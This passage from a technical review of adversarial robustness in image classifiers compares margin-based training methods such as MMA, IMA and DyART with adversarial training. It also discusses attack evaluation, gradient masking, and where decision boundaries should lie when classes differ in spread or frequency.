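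PGD found adversarial examples for the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but failed on most images for the network trained with a midpoint-seeking loss unless the perturbation was large. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, gave a similar result on test images. Nar and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't list the numbers. They don't report how many steps or restarts they used, and they don't describe an adaptive attack.

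Under PGD, the network was almost as accurate on test images as on training images. Nar and colleagues take this as a sign that differential training generalises better than adversarial training, which usually leaves a large gap between the two accuracies. They may be right, but an attack that fails because of poor gradients would also give similar results on both sets, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

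The task is also easy, because with only two classes an attacker has one wrong answer to aim for instead of nine, and planes and horses look very different. The difference between the two training methods is encouraging, since the network and the attack were the same, but it doesn't show how well differential training would work on all ten classes.

### New proposals in 2026

Researchers are still looking for robustness in the last layer. Wang (2026) argues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that the usual weighted sums are more sensitive to changes in the features than distances to class prototypes are. Choosing the nearest prototype puts the boundary halfway between two prototypes, as in the MMC method.

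On ImageNet, replacing the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a plain version of this rule lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's full method reached 60.6%. It mixes stored class averages with averages from the current batch of images, which it groups by the ordinary classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised the robust accuracy of four adversarially trained networks by 1.6 to 5.6 points at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

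The batch averages can jump when a prediction changes, which makes ordinary gradient-based attacks unreliable. Wang therefore creates adversarial examples against two substitutes for the real network, one with the ordinary classifier and one with the jumps smoothed out, and then tries them on the real network. To create them, Wang uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Wang also runs Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and reports the worst result.

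This is a much better test than the ones used for SP loss, but it may still favour the new method. Attacks on the original network use its own gradients, while attacks on the modified network use examples made for a substitute. That difference could account for some of a two-point gain. The main results also start from networks that already had adversarial training, so they don't show that a midpoint boundary can replace it.

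Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reshape the features instead. They assign each class its own block of features and penalise activity outside it. With 512 features and ten classes, each class would get 51. They then derive a "certified" margin, the smallest value over the wrong classes k of

w_y · u / ‖w_y − w_k‖

The proof establishes a margin in feature space, assuming that a clean image's features lie entirely within the correct block and that each class's weights lie within its own block. Samanta and colleagues define the perturbation as a change to the features, so without a Lipschitz bound on the earlier layers, the certificate doesn't guarantee robustness to any change in the image.

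### How far the precedents apply to SP loss

Saturation helped hide the MMC network's weakness. SP loss should cause less saturation because its optimal logits are moderate, so in that respect an SP network should be easier to attack with cross-entropy. An untilted, central boundary in feature space did not keep adversarial examples away from the images, and this geometric failure is more relevant than the saturation.

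Logit squeezing resembles SP loss more closely, but its penalty grows without limit as the logits grow, whereas the SP penalty levels off. Nobody has shown that SP training produces the same local maxima. These precedents make it unlikely that an SP-trained network would correctly classify half of the CIFAR-10 test images under a strong attack at 8/255, but testing this directly requires attacking such a network.

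Such a test would take fairly little computation. An evaluator would attack test images by maximising the difference between each wrong logit and the correct one, using several hundred steps from many random starts. A gradient-free attack would provide a second check, though such attacks missed the problem in both the MMC and the logit-squeezed networks.

Increasing ε to 0.5 would be another simple check. When colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that still scored nearly 40% at this limit, took this as a sign of gradient masking, and then reduced its accuracy to below 5% at ε = 0.031. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls gradually as ε rises, but they tested only up to 0.3.

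## Does enlarging the distance from inputs to the boundary directly work better?

The losses discussed so far act on a network's scores or features and don't directly control the distance from an image to the boundary in pixel space. Other training methods estimate this distance for each training image and adjust the weights to increase it. The best of them withstands strong attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it beats ordinary adversarial training by only about 1.5 percentage points. The evidence also suggests that its robustness comes from larger distances rather than a more central boundary.

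### Raise the score gap at the boundary, not at the image

To increase a margin by gradient descent, one has to know how it changes with the weights. Let φ(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so that the boundary is where φ = 0, and let x̂ be the boundary point closest to the image x. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the speed at which the boundary moves away from x:

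speed = (rate at which φ(x̂) rises) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖

The denominator uses the dual of the norm that measures the margin. If a weight update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.02 and the gradient there has size 4, the boundary recedes by about 0.005.

The formula depends on the gap at x̂, not at the image. For example, if the score is x, doubling the weight leaves the boundary at 0, but adding a positive bias moves the boundary farther from a sample at 1.

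Four methods enlarge the distance from inputs to the boundary: the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) training, and Xu and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). They differ mainly in where they enlarge this distance and how much weight they give each image.

| Method | Where it raises the score gap | Weight of each image |
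|---|---|---|
| Large-margin loss | At the image itself | Larger where the gap's gradient is small |
| Adversarial training | At the worst perturbation found within ε | Larger the more the network favours a wrong class |
| MMA | At the closest boundary point found | Equal |
| IMA | At a boundary point within the image's current radius | Roughly equal |
| DyART | At the closest point found on a smoothed boundary | Larger where the gradient or the margin is small |

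### Estimating the distance from the image alone

Elsayed and colleagues avoid searching for x̂ by using their linear estimate of the distance, the score gap divided by the size of its gradient. For each wrong class, the loss is then

max(0, γ − estimated distance)

where γ is the margin they want. A misclassified image has a negative distance, so its loss exceeds γ. They can apply the same penalty to hidden layers, measuring distance among the outputs of each layer, and they add some cross-entropy to speed up training.

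Differentiating the size of a gradient takes a lot of computation, so the method treats that size as a constant when updating the weights. Training is then only 20% to 60% slower than with cross-entropy on the same hardware, but the penalty can only raise the score gap at the image, where raising it is less useful.

The estimated distance can be far too large. Suppose the score is 1 at a sample and, moving toward the boundary, falls with a slope of 0.1 for a distance of 0.05, then with a slope of 20. The estimated distance is 1/0.1 = 10, but the true distance is about 0.1.

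The MNIST experiments used a γ of 200 or 1,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack sizes suggest, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in L2 distance. An accurate L2 estimate would therefore never reach that target, and the penalty would keep rewarding larger score gaps.

Elsayed and colleagues tested the large-margin loss with FGSM and its iterative version. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, accuracy under FGSM was 44% with the large-margin loss and 33% with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network had no defense, so its 33% accuracy at this perturbation size shows that FGSM missed many adversarial examples. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the true margins.

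Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested the loss again in a simplified form on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Their version penalises only the input margin, and only for the strongest wrong class. They attacked the networks at 8/255 with APGD on the cross-entropy loss and with the full AutoAttack. AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square Attack and targeted versions of APGD and of FAB, an attack that searches for the closest boundary point.

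| Training | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| With a period of ordinary training first | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| With an exponential penalty and a larger weight as well | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.13 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

The fourth network looks much more robust than DyART under APGD but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Larger score gaps could cause this by saturating the softmax and masking the gradients, but Brooks and colleagues don't test that explanation.

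They nevertheless conclude from the APGD column that the period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty improve robustness. The AutoAttack column contradicts these conclusions.

### Finding the closest boundary point

MMA puts the training examples on the boundary. In *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), the central quantity is the shortest successful perturbation, whose length is the input margin. The paper proves that gradient descent on the score gap at that perturbation increases the margin if the step size is suitable. Exact minimisation is out of reach for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates it:

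1. Train on misclassified images with ordinary cross-entropy, since they have no margin to enlarge.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with the perturbation size stored from the last time the image came up.
3. Keep the direction that PGD found and search along it, by repeated halving, for the length at which the label changes.
4. Store this length as the image's estimated margin.
5. If the margin is below a threshold d_max, train on the image at that boundary point.
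6. Also train on the original image, with half as much weight.

Without the last step, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding good boundary points.

Ding and colleagues argue that adversarial training with a fixed ε enlarges margins less reliably than training that enlarges them directly. If ε equals an image's margin, lowering the worst loss within ε increases the margin. If ε is smaller, lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, lowering it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. For example, if an image has a margin of 3 brightness levels and ε is 8, training can reduce the worst loss within 8 levels while the nearest adversarial example moves from 3 levels away to 2.

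To look for this effect, they tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training with ε = 2.5 left 37.8% of them with margins below 0.05 and pushed some others above 2.5. With MMA, only 20.4% ended below 0.05. Some of these may be images the networks never learned to classify.

The theory also predicts that adversarial training will fail if the limit ε is large from the start, when all margins are small. Training that started at an L-infinity limit of 24/255 produced a network with 10.9% accuracy on clean images, barely above chance. Raising the limit gradually from zero over 50 epochs gave 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255.

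For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 network with PGD from ten random starts and with perturbations made the same way for 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

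At the usual perturbation limit, MMA scored less than a point higher than adversarial training and well below TRADES. Its advantage was at perturbations larger than those used in adversarial training. That could be useful when the attack size is unknown, but a later comparison by Xu and colleagues did not find the same advantage.

### Growing a radius around each image

IMA also gives every image its own perturbation size, but increases it in small steps. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the procedure. All radii start at a small value Δ. After each epoch, the algorithm runs PGD within the current radius of each image:

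- If every PGD step keeps the right label, the radius grows by Δ.
- If the label changes between two steps, a binary search between them finds a point on the boundary. The new radius is the average of the old radius and the distance to that point.
- No radius may exceed a limit ε_max.

The training loss combines cross-entropy on clean images with cross-entropy on the boundary points, each labelled with the class of the image it came from. An image contributes no boundary point if the model still classifies it correctly after every PGD step.

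The paper argues that this leads to an equilibrium in which the margins are as large as possible. At a boundary between classes i and j, suppose the boundary points from both classes have the same spatial distribution. Their combined loss at each point is then

−log P_i − log P_j

where P_i and P_j are the softmax probabilities. For a fixed total probability, this is smallest when P_i = P_j, which is already true on the boundary. Moving the boundary would therefore increase the loss.

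This argument shows that training would leave the boundary where it is, but not that the boundary is in the middle. For example, one sample could be at −1, another at 1, and the boundary at 0.9. If both radii are large enough to reach the boundary, both samples contribute the same point, 0.9, with opposite labels. Their loss is then at its minimum, just as it would be if the boundary were at 0.

Growing the radii from zero can centre the boundary. The ball around the sample at 1 reaches the boundary at 0.9 long before the other ball does. Until the other ball reaches the boundary too, only the closer sample contributes a boundary point, so training pushes the boundary away from that sample. If the boundary keeps pace with the growing radius, the two balls meet at 0.

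But the two radii meet only if ε_max is at least 1. With ε_max = 0.5, both stop growing before they meet, and any boundary between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves room for both. According to the separation measurements of Yang and colleagues, the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far enough apart for each to have a margin of 27 brightness levels. With an ε_max of 8/255, IMA would not push the boundary towards the midpoint between them.

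The IMA experiments use 100-step PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based on the logit gap, and SPSA as a separate check. The paper reports better results for IMA than for MMA. Using two losses makes this a stronger test than PGD on cross-entropy alone, but it is still less varied than AutoAttack.

### Training can bring the boundary closer to vulnerable images

A weight update affects the margins of all images, so it can enlarge some and shrink others. Xu and colleagues used their speed formula to measure how often adversarial training shrinks margins. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and computed one more adversarial training update from a batch of images. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images in that batch with margins below 8/255 in one network, and to 29.4% in the other.

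DyART tries to reduce this conflict by giving small margins priority. It adds λ times the average of a cost h(R) to the cross-entropy loss, where R is the margin and

h(R) = e^(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The slope of this cost function is −e^(−αR), so α controls how much more a small margin counts than a large one. The cutoff r₀ stops the method from trying to enlarge margins that are already large.

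Finding x̂ exactly would require a separate calculation for every wrong class at each search step. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the largest wrong logit with a smooth approximation:

(1/β) log Σ_k exp(β z_k)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This is never smaller than the largest wrong logit, so the smoothed boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. With ten classes and their setting of β = 5, the correct logit leads by at most 0.44 on the smoothed boundary. The search uses a modified version of FAB with 20 steps, and each step needs only one gradient calculation. Because the margin cost applies only to correctly classified images, training starts with ten epochs of ordinary cross-entropy.

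On the ordinary network, DyART roughly halved the conflict but did not eliminate it at any stage of training. The boundary moved closer to 15.3% of images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training.

### DyART and adversarial training under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues trained the same large residual network, WideResNet-28-10, with each method and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

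| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

DyART beat adversarial training by 1.5 points at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points at that size, but was 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. The reported variation in the 8/255 results was 0.14 to 0.19 points for these three methods, so the gain over adversarial training is probably real but small. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, DyART reached 18.0% at 8/255 and adversarial training reached 16.5%.

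MMA did much worse here than in its own paper. It was nine points behind adversarial training at 8/255 and also behind at 16/255, where it had previously been ahead. The two comparisons used different training recipes as well as different attacks, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the drop. Either way, training at estimated boundary points did not reliably beat training at a fixed ε.

DyART also trains more slowly. In a timing test with a smaller network, one update took 1,171 milliseconds with the 20-step search, compared with 531 for adversarial training using 10-step PGD and 46 for ordinary training. The table therefore compares methods that use the same networks but different amounts of computation.

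More data made a larger difference than the change of method. When Xu and colleagues added ten million images from a generative model and trained for longer, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and its clean accuracy rose to 93.69%. They did not train a matching network with standard adversarial training on the same images, so this result doesn't show whether DyART still does better than standard training when both use the extra data.

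Experiments by Brooks and colleagues show that DyART can also fail. In their table, its robust accuracy of 33.2% comes from the settings that did best under APGD. The settings with the highest clean accuracy, 84.9%, had a robust accuracy of 18.8% under APGD and only 0.01% under AutoAttack. A loss that targets the input margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even when its gradient formula is correct. The search may miss the closest boundary point, and the other training settings also matter.

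Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's advantage over the large-margin loss to its more accurate margin gradient. This fits the theory, since DyART raises the score gap at x̂ and the large-margin loss raises it at the image. However, their closest comparison apparently also lacked DyART's exponential cost and its much larger weight on the margin term, so it doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. They also didn't include ordinary adversarial training, so it's impossible to say whether 33.2% is a good result for VGG-16.

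### What the boundary looks like around real images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50.

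This table gives the share of images that kept their label under perturbations up to each size, for one ordinary network and one adversarially trained at an L2 limit of 0.5. Each share is the published accuracy at that size divided by the network's accuracy on clean images.

| Perturbation size | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, closest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
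|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

In the ordinary network, 89% of the images had ten perpendicular directions that each reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25. Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards in all of these directions, and the direction in which it was closest remained the most dangerous.

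Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions to the boundary, all at right angles to one another, for every image in both networks. If the boundaries were flat, an exact search would find at most nine. Any direction at right angles to the shortest path to a flat boundary runs parallel to that boundary and never reaches it, and with ten classes an image could face at most nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class. The boundary must therefore bend around the images, so a picture of one surface halfway between two samples leaves out most of the places where an attacker can cross.

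Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and at points between two test images. The boundary was flatter between test images than where attacks crossed it. It can therefore look flat on the line between two images and still bend close to one of them elsewhere.

Adversarial training also usually increased the number of different wrong classes near an image. When an image is near several wrong classes, placing the boundary halfway to one of them doesn't determine how close it is to the others.

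Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary far more than the architecture or test accuracy does. Their two ordinary networks, a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, had very similar boundary distances. Of the adversarially trained networks, the larger had greater distances, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The evidence is limited to two related architectures, and the curvature measurements for the larger network cover only ten images. The measured distances are only upper bounds on the true distances.

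### Do the gains come from centring or from distance?

None of the successful methods needs a midpoint boundary. Suppose two images are 54 brightness levels apart, like the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes. Adversarial training at 8/255 requires a margin of at least 8 levels on each side, so a flat boundary with the best orientation could be anywhere from 8 to 46 levels from the first image. DyART used a cutoff of 16/255 in its main CIFAR-10 experiment, so its penalty for small margins is zero when both margins are at least 16 levels. That leaves a 22-level range in which moving the boundary doesn't change the penalty.

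The boundary's position can also make no difference to MMA. With samples at −1 and 1, a boundary at 0 gives margins of 1 and 1, and a boundary at 0.5 gives margins of 1.5 and 0.5, so the average is 1 in both cases. If d_max is above 1.5, the two samples push the boundary equally in opposite directions, and the boundary at 0.5 stays there.

DyART with α above zero does push the boundary toward the centre in this example, as long as both margins are below the cutoff, because the closer sample gets more weight. Xu and colleagues' tests provide some evidence on whether this matters, since α = 0 gives every image below the cutoff the same weight. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% with α = 0 and 54.69% with α = 3, with all other listed settings the same. However, α = 3 is a very mild setting. Margins below the cutoff are at most 0.063, so an image right next to the boundary has only 1.2 times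 the weight of one at the cutoff. In another set of networks, α = 8 did 0.4 points better than α = 0. The extra weight on small margins accounts for at most a minor part of DyART's robustness.

Measured margins in ordinary networks also suggest that centring the boundary isn't enough and that the total margin has to grow. If a boundary were merely off-centre between two images, their margins, r and r′, would be unequal but would still add up to nearly D, the distance between the images. In the ordinary network that Xu and colleagues examined, however, most of the correctly classified images had margins below 4/255. For any two such images of different classes, r + r′ is less than 8/255, whereas D is at least 54/255. Dividing the same total equally would give each image a margin of less than 4/255, which is too little to withstand an attack at 8/255.

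This suggests a direct test. For pairs of nearby images from different classes, one would estimate both margins with the same strong attack, before and after a change in training, and compute two ratios:

- (r + r′)/D is the share of the gap that the two margins cover.
- r/(r + r′) is ½ when the margins are equal.

For a flat boundary and L2 distance, these ratios separate tilt from position exactly. If the boundary has tilt θ and crosses the line between the images at a fraction t of the way from the first to the second, then r = tD cos θ and r′ = (1 − t)D cos θ, so the first ratio is cos θ and the second is t. With a curved boundary, the first ratio also falls when the boundary bends towards either image.

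Suppose two images on opposite sides of the boundary have margins of 2 and 6 levels before the change. If the margins become 4 and 4, the gain comes from centring. If they become 10 and 30, the boundary is no more central, but both images are five times as far from it. Xu et al., Ding et al. and Paiton et al. report margins for individual images, not for opposing pairs. Their methods for finding boundary points would be enough to make this comparison on existing networks.

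## Is halfway the right target when classes differ or overlap?

The half-distance bound applies to a fixed set of samples. New inputs come from distributions, and the distributions of two classes may overlap, spread out by different amounts or differ in how common they are. Under any of these conditions, the boundary with the lowest robust error can lie well away from the midpoint. (Robust error is 100% minus the true robust accuracy.)

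### Classes with different spreads

Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed. The narrow class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the wide class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The classifier assigns everything below a threshold t to the narrow class, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.2. The attacker therefore succeeds on narrow-class inputs above t − 0.2 and on wide-class inputs below t + 0.2.

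| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 (lowest ordinary error) | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| −0.36 (lowest robust error) | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0 (midpoint of the means) | 5.3% | 7.9% |

With the threshold at the midpoint, a narrow-class input must be four standard deviations above its mean for the attack to work, but a wide-class input must be only one below its mean. The attack therefore succeeds on almost none of the narrow class and on 16% of the wide class. Moving the threshold to −0.36 reduces the narrow class's margin but exposes few more of its inputs to the attack.

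The attack moves the best threshold towards the midpoint here, from −0.50 to −0.36, but it doesn't always stop there. With a limit of 0.8, the best threshold would be 0.13, on the other side. (The wide class is also the likelier one far to the left of the narrow class, but a second threshold there would lower the robust error by less than 0.01 percentage points.)

### Normal classes with equal spreads

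If the spreads are equal, halfway can be exactly right. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. A fraction π of inputs belongs to the class at μ, and the attacker can move an input by an L2 distance of up to ε, which is less than ‖μ‖. The lowest robust error comes from predicting the class at μ when

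(1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ > ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

When the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero, so the boundary bisects the line between the means at a right angle. This boundary minimises both ordinary and robust error for every permitted ε.

The proof has two steps:

1. An attack in effect enlarges the region where the classifier is wrong by ε on all sides. For a normal distribution, a region with a flat edge gains the least probability from this, compared with other regions that start with the same probability. A curved boundary therefore can't beat the best flat one.
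2. Against a flat boundary, the best attack moves every input straight towards it by ε. The result is an ordinary classification problem in which the means are each ε closer to the midpoint, and that problem has a known solution.

If one class is rarer, the best boundary moves towards it, and the attack pushes it further that way. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with means of −1 and 1, an attack size of 0.5 and a class at 1 that makes up 20% of inputs. Their formulas give these errors:

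| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.69 (lowest ordinary error) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.39 (lowest robust error) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| None: always predict the common class | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The threshold with the lowest robust error is beyond the mean of the rare class. It misclassifies 65% of that class without an attack and 81% under attack. The midpoint is much worse overall, but it misclassifies 31% of each class. A classifier can therefore have a low robust error while misclassifying most of a rare class.

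With three classes, the classifier with the lowest robust error may never predict one of them. In another of their examples, the classes have means of −μ, 0 and μ and frequencies of 35%, 30% and 35%, and a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the one with the lowest ordinary error. The middle class's region lies between two thresholds. If they are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can push every input out of the region, so no input in it is classified correctly under attack. The optimal region is therefore either wider than 2ε or absent, and a slight change in the class frequencies can make it vanish. Without that region, there is no boundary to put halfway between the middle class and its neighbours.

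### The boundary should avoid places where inputs are common

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) drop the assumption of normal distributions. In their notation, η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. Without an attacker, error is lowest when the classifier predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least ½. The boundary then runs where the two labels are equally likely, which need not be halfway between the classes.

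They measure a classifier by its adversarial excess risk, which is its robust error minus the lowest possible ordinary error. Two quantities determine it to within a factor of two:

- The ordinary excess risk is the classifier's ordinary error minus the lowest possible one.
- The boundary susceptibility is the probability of an input whose predicted label some perturbation of size r or less can change, whether or not the original prediction is right.

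By their Theorem 2.1, the adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of these two and at least half that sum. The attack adds nothing at an input where no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. If a perturbation does change the label, the attacker can always cause an error, whereas the best ordinary classifier is wrong at most half the time, so each such input adds between ½ and 1.

The same split explains the results for the narrow and wide classes:

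| Threshold | Ordinary excess risk | Susceptibility | Adversarial excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| −0.36 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

The midpoint is a worse boundary than −0.36 because it assigns too much of the wide class to the narrow one, and because more inputs lie within 0.2 of it.

Zhang and colleagues then ask what the best learning method can guarantee on the least favourable distribution, which is called a minimax analysis. The answer depends on β, which describes how smoothly η changes in its least smooth direction, and α, which describes how rarely η is close to ½. When αβ is below 1, the attack contributes an error of order

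r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

This term comes from small patches of input space where the more likely label differs from the one around them, and more training data doesn't reduce it. Ignoring a patch of width h adds ordinary error of order h^(β+1), while keeping it adds susceptibility of order r, because an attacker can move inputs across its edge. It is therefore better to ignore patches narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), for much the same reason that a robust classifier may drop a middle class.

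Ignoring patches raises ordinary error, so there is a trade-off. To describe it, Zhang and colleagues set a budget b for the ordinary excess risk and calculate the lowest adversarial excess risk that a method within the budget can guarantee. For β = 1 and α = ½ in one dimension, the attack's contribution is, up to constant factors:

| Budget b | Contribution of the attack |
|---|---|
| Up to r^(3/2) | r^(1/2) |
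| Between r^(3/2) and r^(3/4) | r / b^(1/3) |
| Above r^(3/4) | r^(3/4) |

If r is 0.0001 and the constants are ignored, raising the budget from a millionth to a thousandth cuts the contribution from 0.01 to 0.001. A larger budget brings no further gain. The theorem requires β to be at most 1, and the budget can't be smaller than the ordinary excess risk that the available data allow.

So for a range of attack sizes, no method can achieve the best rate for both ordinary and adversarial error. With n samples and an attack size of n^(−1/2), the best adversarial rate in this example is n^(−3/8), but a method with the best ordinary rate can guarantee only n^(−1/3). The ratio between these two rates grows very slowly with n and is about 1.8 at a million samples, ignoring constants.

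Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier that ignores some detail, with the amount set by measuring its error under attack on held-out data. They used three measurements from each of 569 breast tumours. Averaged over 17 attack sizes, the test error was 6.4% for their classifier, 6.8% for an adversarially trained network and 9.6% for a robust version of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule. These results come from one small dataset, so they are weak evidence about images.

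### When the training data contain few samples of one class

Gao and colleagues present the midpoint as a remedy for imbalanced data. They started with two classes of equal size, removed up to 97% of the points from one, and trained a two-layer network on the remaining data. With 97% removed, the cross-entropy boundary was far from the larger class, and the SP focal boundary was closer to the middle.

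This fits the theory of the two losses, in which imbalance slows centring under cross-entropy but doesn't affect the SP optimum if every sample reaches its target. However, the evidence consists of plots, with no test accuracy, margin measurements or adversarial attacks.

Whether the boundary should be halfway depends on why one class is rare in the training data. If that class will be just as rare in use and the aim is a low overall error, the results of Dobriban and colleagues favour a boundary closer to the rare class. Cross-entropy erred in the same direction. In the toy test, the classes are equally common in reality and the data are missing by accident, so a halfway boundary is a better target if the classes have similar spreads.

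It can also make sense to move the boundary past the midpoint, away from the rare class, because a few samples don't show well how far their class extends. Suppose one class is spread evenly from −2 to −1 and the other from 1 to 2. If we have 100 samples of the first class and three of the second, the samples closest to the gap are on average at −1.01 and 1.25. The midpoint between them is on average 0.12, which is too close to the rare class because the midpoint between the classes themselves is 0.

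Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the classes are equally common in the test data and bound the test error by a quantity that, for two classes, grows with

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the smallest margins of the two classes and n₁ and n₂ are their sample counts. Shifting the boundary without turning it leaves γ₁ + γ₂ unchanged. The sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), so the rarer class gets the larger margin.

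If 97% of one class is missing, the rare class should get a margin 2.4 times as large as the common class's, or 71% of the total. Cao and colleagues note that the bound may not be tight. A tighter one would make the margins proportional to n^(−1/3), which gives the rare class 76%. They say their method deliberately doesn't lead to the maximum-margin solution. Their margins are gaps between scores, and they aim for accuracy on new inputs, so the formula doesn't establish which boundary is best against an attack.

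### The smallest margin and the average margin

In Tanay and Griffin's experiment, making room for a few noise images brought the maximum-margin boundary close to most of the others. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the attack size. Suppose one class has nine samples at (4, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the other class is its mirror image through the origin. Compare two straight boundaries through the origin:

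| Boundary | Smallest margin | Average margin | Safe at attack size 0.9 | Safe at attack size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest smallest margin | 0.97 | 0.97 | 100% | 0% |
| Largest average margin | 0.03 | 3.60 | 90% | 90% |

The maximum-margin boundary is the better choice against small attacks and much the worse one against larger attacks.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same conflict in real data. They trained a linear classifier by gradient descent to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The smallest margin rose towards that of the SVM, as the theory of Soudry and colleagues predicts, but the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero. Linear and deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, although Wu and Yu could only estimate the margins of the deeper ones. They add that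 the two margins don't conflict in some cases, such as highly symmetrical data.

They then trained networks to have a large average margin between features and a small Lipschitz constant. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average input margin rose from 0.09 to 0.31; the Lipschitz penalty alone raised it to 0.26. Accuracy under a 1,000-step L2 attack of size 0.2 rose from 40% to 60%, but the attack probably missed many adversarial examples. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 37% to 36% when the attack size rose from 0.3 to 0.4, whereas ordinary networks in the study by Paiton and colleagues had almost no robust images left at 0.5.

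The average margin is a poor guide to where the boundary should go. As in the earlier MMA example, it doesn't change when a flat boundary shifts between two classes of equal size. If nine samples are at −1 and one is at 1, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.9 raises the average margin from 1 to 1.72 but cuts the rare sample's margin from 1 to 0.1.

### Larger margins can cost accuracy

Where classes lie close together or overlap, a larger margin for some inputs means errors on others. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue that this explains part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They found that adversarial training enlarges margins more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they limit this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data.

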